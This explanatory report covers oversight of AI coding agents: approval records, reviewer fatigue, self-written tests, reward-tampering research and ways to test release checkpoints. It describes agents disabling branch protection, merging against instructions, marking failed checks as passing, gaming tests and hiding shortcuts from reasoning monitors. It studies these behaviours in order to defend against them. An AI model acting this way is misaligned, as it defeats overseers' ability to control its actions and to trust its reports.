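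The study covers all 786 pull requests merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. At least 83% involved agents, judging by their labels and the accounts that opened them. Excluding a bot's routine updates, 103 of 391 merges passed the test in the first ten weeks, when administrators could mostly ignore the approval rule. During a five-day transition, 41 of 59 passed. From 3 October, when enforcement stayed on, all 263 merges into the main branch passed.

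Of those 263 merges, 71 (27%) were approved only from Manji's account, and an agent session submitted every one of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, labels show that an agent also worked on the change. GitHub's record of these merges looks the same as a record of one person checking another's work.

For some of the 71 approvals, Manji had decided and a session passed the decision on. For others, Manji left the decision to a session, with instructions to review the change critically. GitHub stores the account, version, verdict and time of each approval, none of which distinguishes the two cases. The saved transcripts show that a session issued the approval command, but not whose judgement it was based on. Manji kept no separate record, so nobody can now tell who made each decision.

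The other 192 merges had an approval from an engineer's account, but they aren't a purely human comparison group. One engineer reported using agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews. The engineer then checked the findings and decided whether to post them. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so couldn't check how often this happened.

Merges without the required evidence had three main causes. Agents switched enforcement off for individual merges, a script recorded failed checks as passing, and an agent merged a series of changes through working branches that the rule did not cover. Agents could switch enforcement off because the account that approved changes could also alter the protection settings, a combination that the Clark–Wilson model forbids.

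### Manji's lessons

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and recording who made each decision. Separate accounts aren't enough on GitHub, because an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. The repository therefore has to count only approvals from a list of people. The decision record also has to come through a channel that only the person deciding can use, because a record the agent can write doesn't show that a person decided.

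The agents must also be unable to change the protection settings. Manji had written 45 standing corrections for the agents, but a technical control fully backed only three of them. Earlier, an agent explicitly told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests.

Teams should also state which branches the rule covers and record the version and time of every approval and check. A reviewer who has a condition should refuse approval and state the condition in the refusal. One engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", and both were merged into the main branch before the precondition was met, because GitHub counts a conditional approval as an approval.

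Most of these recommendations are untested. Three days after the study period ended, agents at Bashi AI were still using the lead's account. The study covers one three-person startup, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with an AI's help. The two engineers who answered questions about their reviews work for Manji, and no auditor has assessed the evidence. The 27% share is therefore weak evidence about other companies. But the identity problem will arise wherever agents can approve work through a person's account. A deployment token tied to one version doesn't solve it, because the token service would treat the agent's approval as the manager's.

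### A reviewer that approves 99% of requests

A company that knows who or what reviewed each request still has to find out whether the reviews are any good. OpenAI's Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether the coding agent Codex may act outside its sandbox, shows why the company can't judge this from the approval rate.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

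Auto-review approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99.0%. A reviewer that approved all 720 without reading them would have made the same decision on those 713. So a 99% approval rate could come from a careful reviewer who receives mostly harmless requests or from one who checks nothing.

Measuring skill requires test requests that are known to be dangerous. Auto-review refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security settings, and 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions were meant to make the agent steal secrets, upload data or run hostile code. If all seven refusals in the illustration were right and Auto-review catches 90.3% of dangerous requests in real use, it would have missed about 0.75 dangerous actions in the 10,000. That would be a good result, but this estimate assumes that real dangers are as easy to recognize as artificial ones.

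People's approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts probably concern safe commands. Tests on dangerous commands are more informative. In Anthropic's tests, as the software vendor Hyrax reports them, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells a product that uses such a classifier, so an independent test would be more convincing, but the difference between people and the classifier is very large.

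### Approval fatigue

The decline over a session is an example of approval fatigue, in which people who receive many requests stop paying attention to them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant prompts can therefore make a system less secure. Some users give Codex full access, which removes the sandbox's protection. Others write exceptions that are far too broad. A sizable minority of OpenAI's staff, for example, had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. Users who do neither may keep approving commands they don't understand.

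*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports part of this argument with 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that didn't describe what the command would do. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because users who had no trouble didn't file reports.

Reducing the number of prompts doesn't necessarily restore attention. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes exceeded its task. Some approved each action. Others first wrote rules such as "never delete" or "ask before spending", which cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. The people who wrote rules blocked less of the overreach, by 20 percentage points. They had mostly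 chosen "ask", and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The two designs differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that fewer prompts caused the worse decisions.

Developers also report approving actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or changing deployment settings, without close review. The share was 67% among the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Only 20% of respondents kept or checked a log of their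 agents' actions.

The survey relies on self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers. It also can't explain why developers who knew of incidents reported less scrutiny, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the command is familiar. But the survey does show that an organization can't assume people who review code carefully will also examine a request to deploy.

What the prompt contains makes a measurable difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one case, the user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the full invoices. Each volunteer saw one of four displays:

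| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

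The difference between the last two displays could be chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers might do worse in practice, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe, and someone who has just approved 700 harmless ones has less reason to expect a problem.

### When the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and it can keep up with the amount of code that agents produce. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) argues that this amount quickly exceeds what people can review thoroughly. A separate reviewer also only has to decide whether an action should go ahead, whereas the agent has to finish the task, which can make an approval requirement look like an obstacle.

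However, separating the jobs doesn't give the reviewer different knowledge. Suppose an agent considers 100 dangerous actions, recognizes and drops 90, and proposes the other ten. A reviewer that misses 10% of all dangerous actions would let about one of the ten through if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's. A reviewer that uses the same model and misses exactly the same cases as the agent would let all ten through. Both reviewers would catch 90% in a test that covered all 100 actions, so the company couldn't tell from the test which kind it had.

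Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. An organization can find out where by testing the reviewer on dangerous actions that the organization's own agents proposed. It can also use a reviewer model from another developer, although models trained on similar data may still make some of the same mistakes. As Manji notes, a person who only checks an AI reviewer's findings has a similar problem, because they may never look at what the reviewer missed.

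Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so it wouldn't catch an agent weakening a test inside its workspace. OpenAI's testers also misled it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues don't present it as a guarantee or as protection against a model that hides its intentions.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

A passing automated test doesn't show that someone independent decided if the agent wrote the test, because the agent's own judgement then determined what counts as correct. This is true even though the test gives the same result however many times it runs. The agent could get its work accepted without deleting a failing test, by writing a test that the work passes.

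*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often generated tests treat a fault as correct behavior. Regression tests are meant to detect later changes that break something that used to work. The researchers took 145 past changes to three widely used Python projects and introduced small faults, such as a reversed comparison. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some other test could detect. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version.

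Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. In one example, the fault made an ordinary function call raise an error, and the generated test required that error. Most of the remaining tests passed on both versions or failed on both.

Test-generation tools typically make this worse by keeping only the tests that pass on the current code, which discards any test that fails because it reveals a fault. The researchers kept some failing tests so that they could count them, but an ordinary tool would not have.

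After the project's later changes, 83% to 91% of the bad tests still enforced the faulty behavior. If a release workflow requires every test to pass, such a test will block a repair of the fault, and an agent may respond by undoing the repair.

The 8% to 17% range applies only to tests of code that already contains a fault, not to all generated tests. The faults were artificial, and a stronger model might recognize more of them. Agents can also write good tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), tests by Claude detected 75% of deliberately introduced errors, compared with 57% for tests written by people. Both findings can be true because a test that closely describes what the code does now will catch later errors if the code is right, but if the code is wrong, the test will fail when someone fixes it.

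For the same reason, the common practice of breaking code on purpose to confirm that a test fails can't solve this problem. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this practice, which exposes tests that never fail. But a test that enforces a fault will also fail when the code changes, so it looks effective.

A test's expected result has to come from somewhere other than the code. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a separate agent that writes a test from the bug report, the public documentation, and the existing code and tests, without seeing the repair. The test should fail before the repair and pass afterwards. In the release workflow, people could write or approve the expected results for payments and refunds, and let the agent write further tests around them.

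### Comparing the remedies

Separate agent accounts are the easiest remedy and should come first, because without them nobody can tell whether a person approved anything. They also need a rule that counts only people's approvals and a login the agent can't use. But they don't make anyone read more carefully. If a manager approves whatever an agent recommends, the record will still correctly show that a person approved it.

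An approval record can include the basis for a decision as well as who made it. For example, the manager could record that they read the whole change, or that an agent read it and they checked the agent's findings. An auditor could then tell these cases apart. The record still depends on the manager's honesty, and if every routine change requires a statement, people will soon fill it in without thinking.

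Smaller changes make each review easier. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes difficult to review. *The software industry* (apenwarr, 2026) describes teams that limit each pull request to about 500 lines, so a 6,000-line feature becomes twelve requests. However, twelve approvals can add to fatigue, and a harmful effect may appear only when the parts are combined. Someone therefore has to review the combined change before release.

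In sampled deep review, a person thoroughly examines a random selection of changes, ideally checking them against something other than the code. At Bashi AI, one engineer ran a new test five times and found that it failed three times, although the automated check had passed. If reviewers examine 10% of changes and recognize every bad one they examine, they have a 10% chance of catching a particular bad change. If the same fault occurs in 20 changes, they have an 88% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Sampling is therefore good at exposing bad habits, including careless approvals, but it can't be relied on to stop an irreversible harmful action. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests combining sampling with other evidence, such as how long approvals take and how often reviewers refuse.

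Suppose a manager has five hours a week to review 100 changes, or three minutes for each. If only ten involve protected actions, the manager could spend 20 minutes on each of those and ten minutes on each of ten others chosen at random, while automated review handles the remaining 80. Anthropic's Claude Code team divides its work similarly, according to Willison, with people still reviewing critical changes and the team increasingly relying on automated review for the product's outer layers. The agent must not be able to decide which changes count as critical, or it could send its own deployments to the automated reviewer.

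## Can training make an agent leave its checks in place?

Training can make an agent much less likely to interfere with its checks, but the results so far are too uneven for training to replace outside enforcement. Training can also cause the problem, because a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to change the tests.

### How training rewards an altered test

Models learn much of their coding skill through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

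Suppose an attempt scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and the model makes 100 attempts at a hard bug. In 98 of them it tries to repair the code, and it succeeds in 10. In the other two it deletes the failing test, which works both times. Deleting the test scores 1 on average and attempting a repair scores about 0.10, so training makes deletion more common.

Like training, a workflow search such as AFlow's keeps whatever scores well, but it doesn't change the model. It produces a file that people can read and compare with the previous version, and they can restore the previous version if they need to. Training changes the model's parameters, so a habit learned in training carries over to every workflow the model later works in, and reviewers can't find it by comparing two files. Good habits carry over too, although Shao and colleagues showed that a new workflow can weaken a model's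 refusals without changing the model.

### When an agent gains by tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) analysed when an agent benefits from interfering with its own reward. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward it observes. They draw actions, events and rewards as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no path leads from an action through the reward program to a later reward, the agent gains nothing by changing that program. If there is a path, the agent may gain, but the diagram can't prove that it has an incentive to make the change.

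A release agent could edit the test suite, which changes the program that computes its reward. It could also leave the suite alone and feed it a fake result. Everitt and colleagues treat these as separate problems because they need different remedies.

One example is a small grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward program wrongly rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program directly. An agent that only maximizes reward changes the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

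One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward program, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, so that it gains nothing by changing the program. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent may then try to stop anyone else from changing the program. In the grid world, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A release agent of this kind would never change the tests, but it would also resist the company's attempts to replace a bad one.

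Another version plans as if its current goal will govern all its later actions. It has no reason to edit the program or avoid the user, and it collects diamonds as intended. This result assumes that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend on the state of the world, not on the program. This design also doesn't help if the company specified the wrong reward.

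### Asking about actions the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for cases where the agent can tamper with its own feedback. At each step, the agent picks one action to carry out and, independently, one action to ask a supervisor about. The supervisor scores the second action, taking its long-term effects into account, and training uses only that score.

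Suppose a release agent can either repair the code, which the supervisor scores at 1, or alter the score recorder so that it adds 10 to the next score, which the supervisor scores at 0. With ordinary feedback, the agent gets a score for the action it has just carried out. Repairing earns 1 and tampering earns 0 + 10 = 10, so training favors tampering. With decoupled feedback there are four cases:

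| Action carried out | Action the supervisor scores | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Repair | 1 |
| Repair | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Repair | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

If the agent picks each action half the time, repairing averages 6 and tampering averages 5. If it tampers with probability p, the averages are 1 + 10p and 10p. Repairing always averages 1 more than tampering, which is the true difference, because tampering inflates both scores equally.

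The method depends on that equal inflation. Suppose the altered recorder adds 10 only when the question is about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p. Repairing then averages 1 and tampering averages 10p, so training favors tampering if p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues think equal inflation is too strong an assumption for many real settings. They suspect the method can still work if actions that inflate their own feedback are rare enough, as they are in this example when p is below 0.1.

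The method was tested in a simulated world where an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
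| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably accidental. Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. An agent that learns only from the supervisor's judgment of its current action gains nothing by setting up a chance to tamper later. The approval agent without decoupling still tampered when the blocks happened to be on its path, and decoupling removed most of those cases.

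The detector caught all tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

Decoupling makes the supervisor's job harder. In the experiment, a network trained on the true reward gave the approvals, but a manager would have to predict the effects of workflow changes that nobody had made.

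### MONA and what it costs

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also replaced distant rewards with approval, this time for language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards of all later steps, r₁ + r₂ + r₃ and so on. Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), credits it with r₁ + A₁, where A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer must not use the actual outcome to make this estimate.

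In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, then code that passed them and failed the researchers' own tests. With MONA, it scored lower on the measured reward but higher on the researchers' tests. Both methods used the same feedback, and the researchers ran each ten times.

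In another experiment, the model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the artificial data, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more harshly for some nationalities, and the monitor almost never penalized this. The model trained with MONA did not learn to encode nationality this way.

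In the release workflow, an agent might loosen a test setting in one step and collect the reward for passing in a later one. With MONA, that later reward doesn't reinforce the edit, because only the overseer's opinion of the edit counts. The overseer could still approve an edit that looks like routine tidying, such as the one that removed the detector's markers.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test outputs. It also fails if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the outcome after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the hidden nationality signals came back.

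The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, beat a champion in 2016 partly with a move that experts first took for a mistake. A program trained with MONA would probably never have learned to play it. This matters for workflow redesign, which aims partly to find arrangements that people would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead. Models have become much more capable since then, so that advice may no longer hold.

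### When cheating spreads to other behavior

Rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to misbehave in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in late 2025. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the test program early with a code that signals success. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. For example, when it worked on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time.

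Adding one line to the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable there cut the model's later misbehavior by 75% to 90%. Plausibly, permission keeps a model that is rewarded for cheating from learning to break rules in general, so it learns only the specific cheat. The added line did not protect the tests, because the model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks.

Other teams have found less spread from cheating to broader misalignment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found some spread outside Anthropic's own training tasks. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat and sometimes found new tricks in new environments, but did not become broadly misaligned. That model was trained only by reinforcement learning, while Anthropic's was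 first given descriptions of the tricks, which may explain part of the difference.

### Penalizing what a model writes

Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and developers may be tempted to train the model not to write about cheating. Google did this by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

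If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement over the same period.

This was one small run, not part of any production model. But in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' detector failed in much the same way, which suggests that an organization should keep any monitor it relies on out of the training reward.

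### Teaching reasons

Training seems to carry over better when the examples explain good conduct as well as show it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

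A set of conversations with only 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) did as well as the largest set of dilemmas, which had 85 million. In these conversations, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asked the model for advice. The model trained on them also did better on an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment audit. The quality of the answers mattered most. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the misbehavior rate was 19%.

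These dilemmas are more dramatic than skipping a review because a fix looks small, and Kutasov and colleagues don't report whether the training reduced such everyday shortcuts. They also found that training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score but not the results on separate audits, so an agent can score well on the test and still have problems elsewhere.

### Disposition or enforcement

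The best argument for relying on an agent's disposition is that enforcement covers only what somebody foresaw. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defenses. The models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 support that concern. An agent that isn't disposed to bypass a check is safer even where the check has a gap. If its new folder tool changes the live website, the agent can stop and ask, even though no rule mentions the tool.

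Nobody can yet confirm that an agent will be disposed to leave its checks in place in every situation that matters. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that identical alignment training can produce different values, depending on which documents about its intended character the model was trained on beforehand.

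Passing tests before release doesn't prove that an agent will leave its checks in place. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that seen in the incidents. OpenAI describes models that act on what they believe their grader rewards. Such a model would behave well whenever it recognized a test, so its results would look like those of a model that cared about the rules.

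Even if training makes agents much less likely to skip their checks, some risk remains when they act often. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 releases a year, and training cuts the rate at which they try to skip approval from 1% to 0.1%, or ten attempts a year. If the token check on the live server stops 99% of attempts, independently of the training, about one unapproved release gets through every ten years. The check alone would let through about one a year, and training alone would leave ten. It is doubtful that the two are independent, since a model that keeps trying to skip approval may also be good at finding holes in the check.

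For protected actions, the evidence supports using training alongside enforcement, not in place of it. Most organizations also buy their models and have little say in how the supplier trains them. A new version can behave differently, but the live server will still require the same token.

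## How can one test whether the checkpoints hold?

A company can test some parts of its release process completely and others only by sampling. A program can follow every path through a workflow graph and try every input to a small rule that decides on deployments. Nobody can try every task an agent might get or every change a manager might review, so tests of the agent and the manager can only estimate how often each fails.

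### What a pass means

| What the company tests | How | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow graph | Search every path | No path in the graph reaches deployment without approval |
| The live server's rule | Try every combination of inputs | The rule allows only approved versions |
| The agent's behavior | Run sample tasks | Failures are probably rare on tasks like these |
| The manager's judgement | Submit versions with known faults | The manager probably misses few faults of these kinds |

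The live server's rule has few enough inputs that every combination can be tested. The server checks whether the deployment token has a valid signature, is in date, has a digest that matches the files and is unused. It also queries the approval service, which can return yes, return no or fail to reply. That makes 2⁴ × 3 = 48 combinations, and the server should install the version in exactly one of them.

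Trying each combination once doesn't show what happens when two requests arrive together. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) covered such cases for SoundGate, a gate that decides whether an agent's action may take effect. A model checker, which explores every state a system can reach, examined up to 75 million states of a formal model of the gate. The verification exposed two bugs. Because a model can differ from the running program, Khan also compared the two on 12 million operations and found no difference.

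An exhaustive check therefore still depends on evidence from a sample of cases that the model matches the real system. Agentproof's coverage search follows every path in its graph, but Xavier and colleagues used only 27 simplified examples to test whether the tool builds the right graph. It found every step and arrow in them but misread some human steps. The model's size also limits which faults a check can find. The eleven invariants in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) held in every state of a bounded model with one or two agents and a clock that ran for only a few steps, so the check would miss a fault that takes longer to appear.

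### Planting faults

The company can remove a checkpoint on purpose to see whether its tests detect the change. Software engineers call this mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and count how many of the faults the tests detect. For the release workflow, one copy could lack the approval step, another could include a way around it, and a third could deploy after approval is refused.

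Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in ten workflows and ran the agents almost 30,000 times. They compared three ordinary test suites. The best one, modelled on a developer's quick check of the main functions, caught 71.7% of the faults that changed how agents used tools or handed over work, but only 55.9% of the faults that let an agent make a call the original workflow had forbidden. Deleted restrictions were the hardest faults to detect, with the ordinary suites catching 19% to 28% of them.

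Nothing breaks when a restriction disappears, and an agent seldom tries the forbidden call on its own. Ordinary releases would likewise still succeed without the approval step, and would finish sooner, so a useful test has to try to deploy an unapproved version and confirm that the attempt fails. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's full suite, which includes a test for every forbidden call, caught every fault, but that score was guaranteed because they counted only faults that at least one of those tests could detect. The agents also ran on a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the other percentages may not carry over to current systems.

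*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) pairs faulty records with nearly identical sound ones and subtracts the false alarm rate from the detection rate, because a verifier that rejected everything would catch every planted fault. A verifier that catches 90% of the faulty records and rejects 20% of the sound ones scores 0.70. One that always gives the same answer scores zero in 12 of the 13 categories.

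Planted faults can also expose a weak verifier. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, studied a program that checks evidence about AI agents' work before publication. An outside engineer had found that it accepted false headline numbers because it compared them with an empty file and found no mismatch. Hill uses the term "vacuous pass" for a check that reports success without examining anything.

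Hill then deleted the verifier's 112 refusal statements one at a time. For 75 of them, no test failed. After Hill fixed four more defects found by hand, the tests still covered only 39 of 119 refusals. Writing a test for each refusal raised this to 112 of 119, and later to all 146 in a larger version. The outside engineer then found another vacuous pass. Deleting refusals can't reveal a missing one, so a company should also compare its tests with its list of required checks. Hill studied only Hill's own software, so these figures are weak evidence about other verifiers.

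It also helps to finish the tests before choosing which faults to plant, as in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026). Otherwise people may write tests for those specific faults.

The company can test the manager similarly, by mixing versions with known faults into the ordinary requests. The checkpoint service must not issue a working token for these versions, or a mistake in the test could put one on the live website.

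### Tasks the agent should not finish

ImpossibleBench measured cheating with tests that an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. For the release agent, testers could have the manager refuse a version or keep the approval service from replying. The agent should then report that it could not release the version.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses tasks in which the agent should stop because a tool fails, the evidence conflicts or a new risk appears. Agents did the right thing in 62.6% of 1,637 runs. In 27.6%, the problem appeared in a tool's result and the agent went ahead anyway. In 8.6%, the agent never came across the problem, and in 1.2% it acted before the problem was visible. In most of the failures the agent already had the information, so better warnings would help with only a minority of them.

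The test set should also include ordinary releases, because an agent that always gave up would pass every other test. Testers should record separately whether the agent attempted the deployment and whether it described the outcome truthfully, because an agent may stop correctly and still report that the release succeeded.

### Checking the stored records

Manji used GitHub's records to recompute whether each merge had met the company's rule. The company can do the same for deployments by starting from the live server's own history. For each installed version, a program looks for an approval of its exact digest that was valid at the time. Starting from the approval log would miss any deployment with no entry there.

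A conventional program should apply the rule. Alamdari and colleagues found that language models judge whether rules about order were followed less accurately when the relevant events are further apart or when there are more rules. In their method, a model only labels the events, and a program then applies the rule. Even with small models as labellers, this method matched or beat frontier models that judged the whole record. The server's records already contain versions and times, so the deployment check doesn't need a model.

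The audit should count attempts and completed actions separately, because the number of attempts is evidence about the agent, while the number of unapproved deployments is evidence about the safeguards. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) explains that a refused request belongs in the audit history but had no effect on the outside world. The two counts can differ greatly. In the *LEANGUARD* (2026) experiments, agents with no guard made at least 499 calls that broke the rules, but only 33 of them went through and changed anything.

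Some deployments may have no usable record. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) puts unevaluated actions in a separate category, neither compliant nor in violation. For a protected action, I would treat every such case as an incident until someone explains it. If the company counted these cases as compliant, losing records would improve its results.

### Switching the monitor off

A fail-closed system should refuse a deployment when the monitor is missing. To test this, the company can stop the monitor on a copy of the live system and try to deploy. It should repeat the attempt with a damaged policy file and with a log that accepts no new entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) includes 32 cases of this kind in a set of 313, along with 54 normal operations used to measure whether the system is still usable. The correct verdict for each case is set in advance.

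A deployment can also fail for an unrelated reason, such as a mistyped server address. Testers should therefore confirm that an approved version installs when the monitor is running, then change only the monitor. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a similar test for permissions. The test passes only if the enforcement layer refuses the ordinary login, a login with one extra permission can perform the intended operation, and other nearby destructive operations remain unavailable.

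The company should also test what happens while the manager is still deciding. Khan examined five widely used agent frameworks that can pause for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step could take effect during the pause, even if the person later refused approval. The problem did not appear in ordinary customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time.

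Normal use may never test a block. In the ordinary trials that *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes, the agent broke the rule whenever the block was not running but never tried to when it was. To test the block, the researchers had to tell an agent to attempt the forbidden change. In at least two of the four trials they ran this way, the agent made a real attempt and the block stopped it.

### How much a clean result proves

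Suppose a check fails on a fraction p of attempts. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result is the p for which this chance equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For the 704 refusals in the test of the Unfireable Safety Kernel, the formula gives a bound of about 0.4%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a bound of 0.1% requires about 2,995 attempts without a failure. That bound would still allow ten failures in 10,000 attempts. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and if the company then repairs the check, it has to start counting again.

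Here n is the number of attempts to cross a gate, which may be far smaller than the number of runs. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents tried to cross a gate in only five of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all five attempts. With n = 5, the exact upper bound on the gate's failure rate is 45%, whereas using n = 90 would wrongly give 3.3%. All five attempts came from the same agent, so they may not have been independent. Several hundred rewordings of one request can likewise amount to little more than a single trial.

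The bound also covers only attempts like those in the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that the tests must represent real use and that success must carry over to cases outside the test set. A clean result is also weaker evidence about rare failures. By Kaur's formula, a run of 520 trials with no failures is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%.

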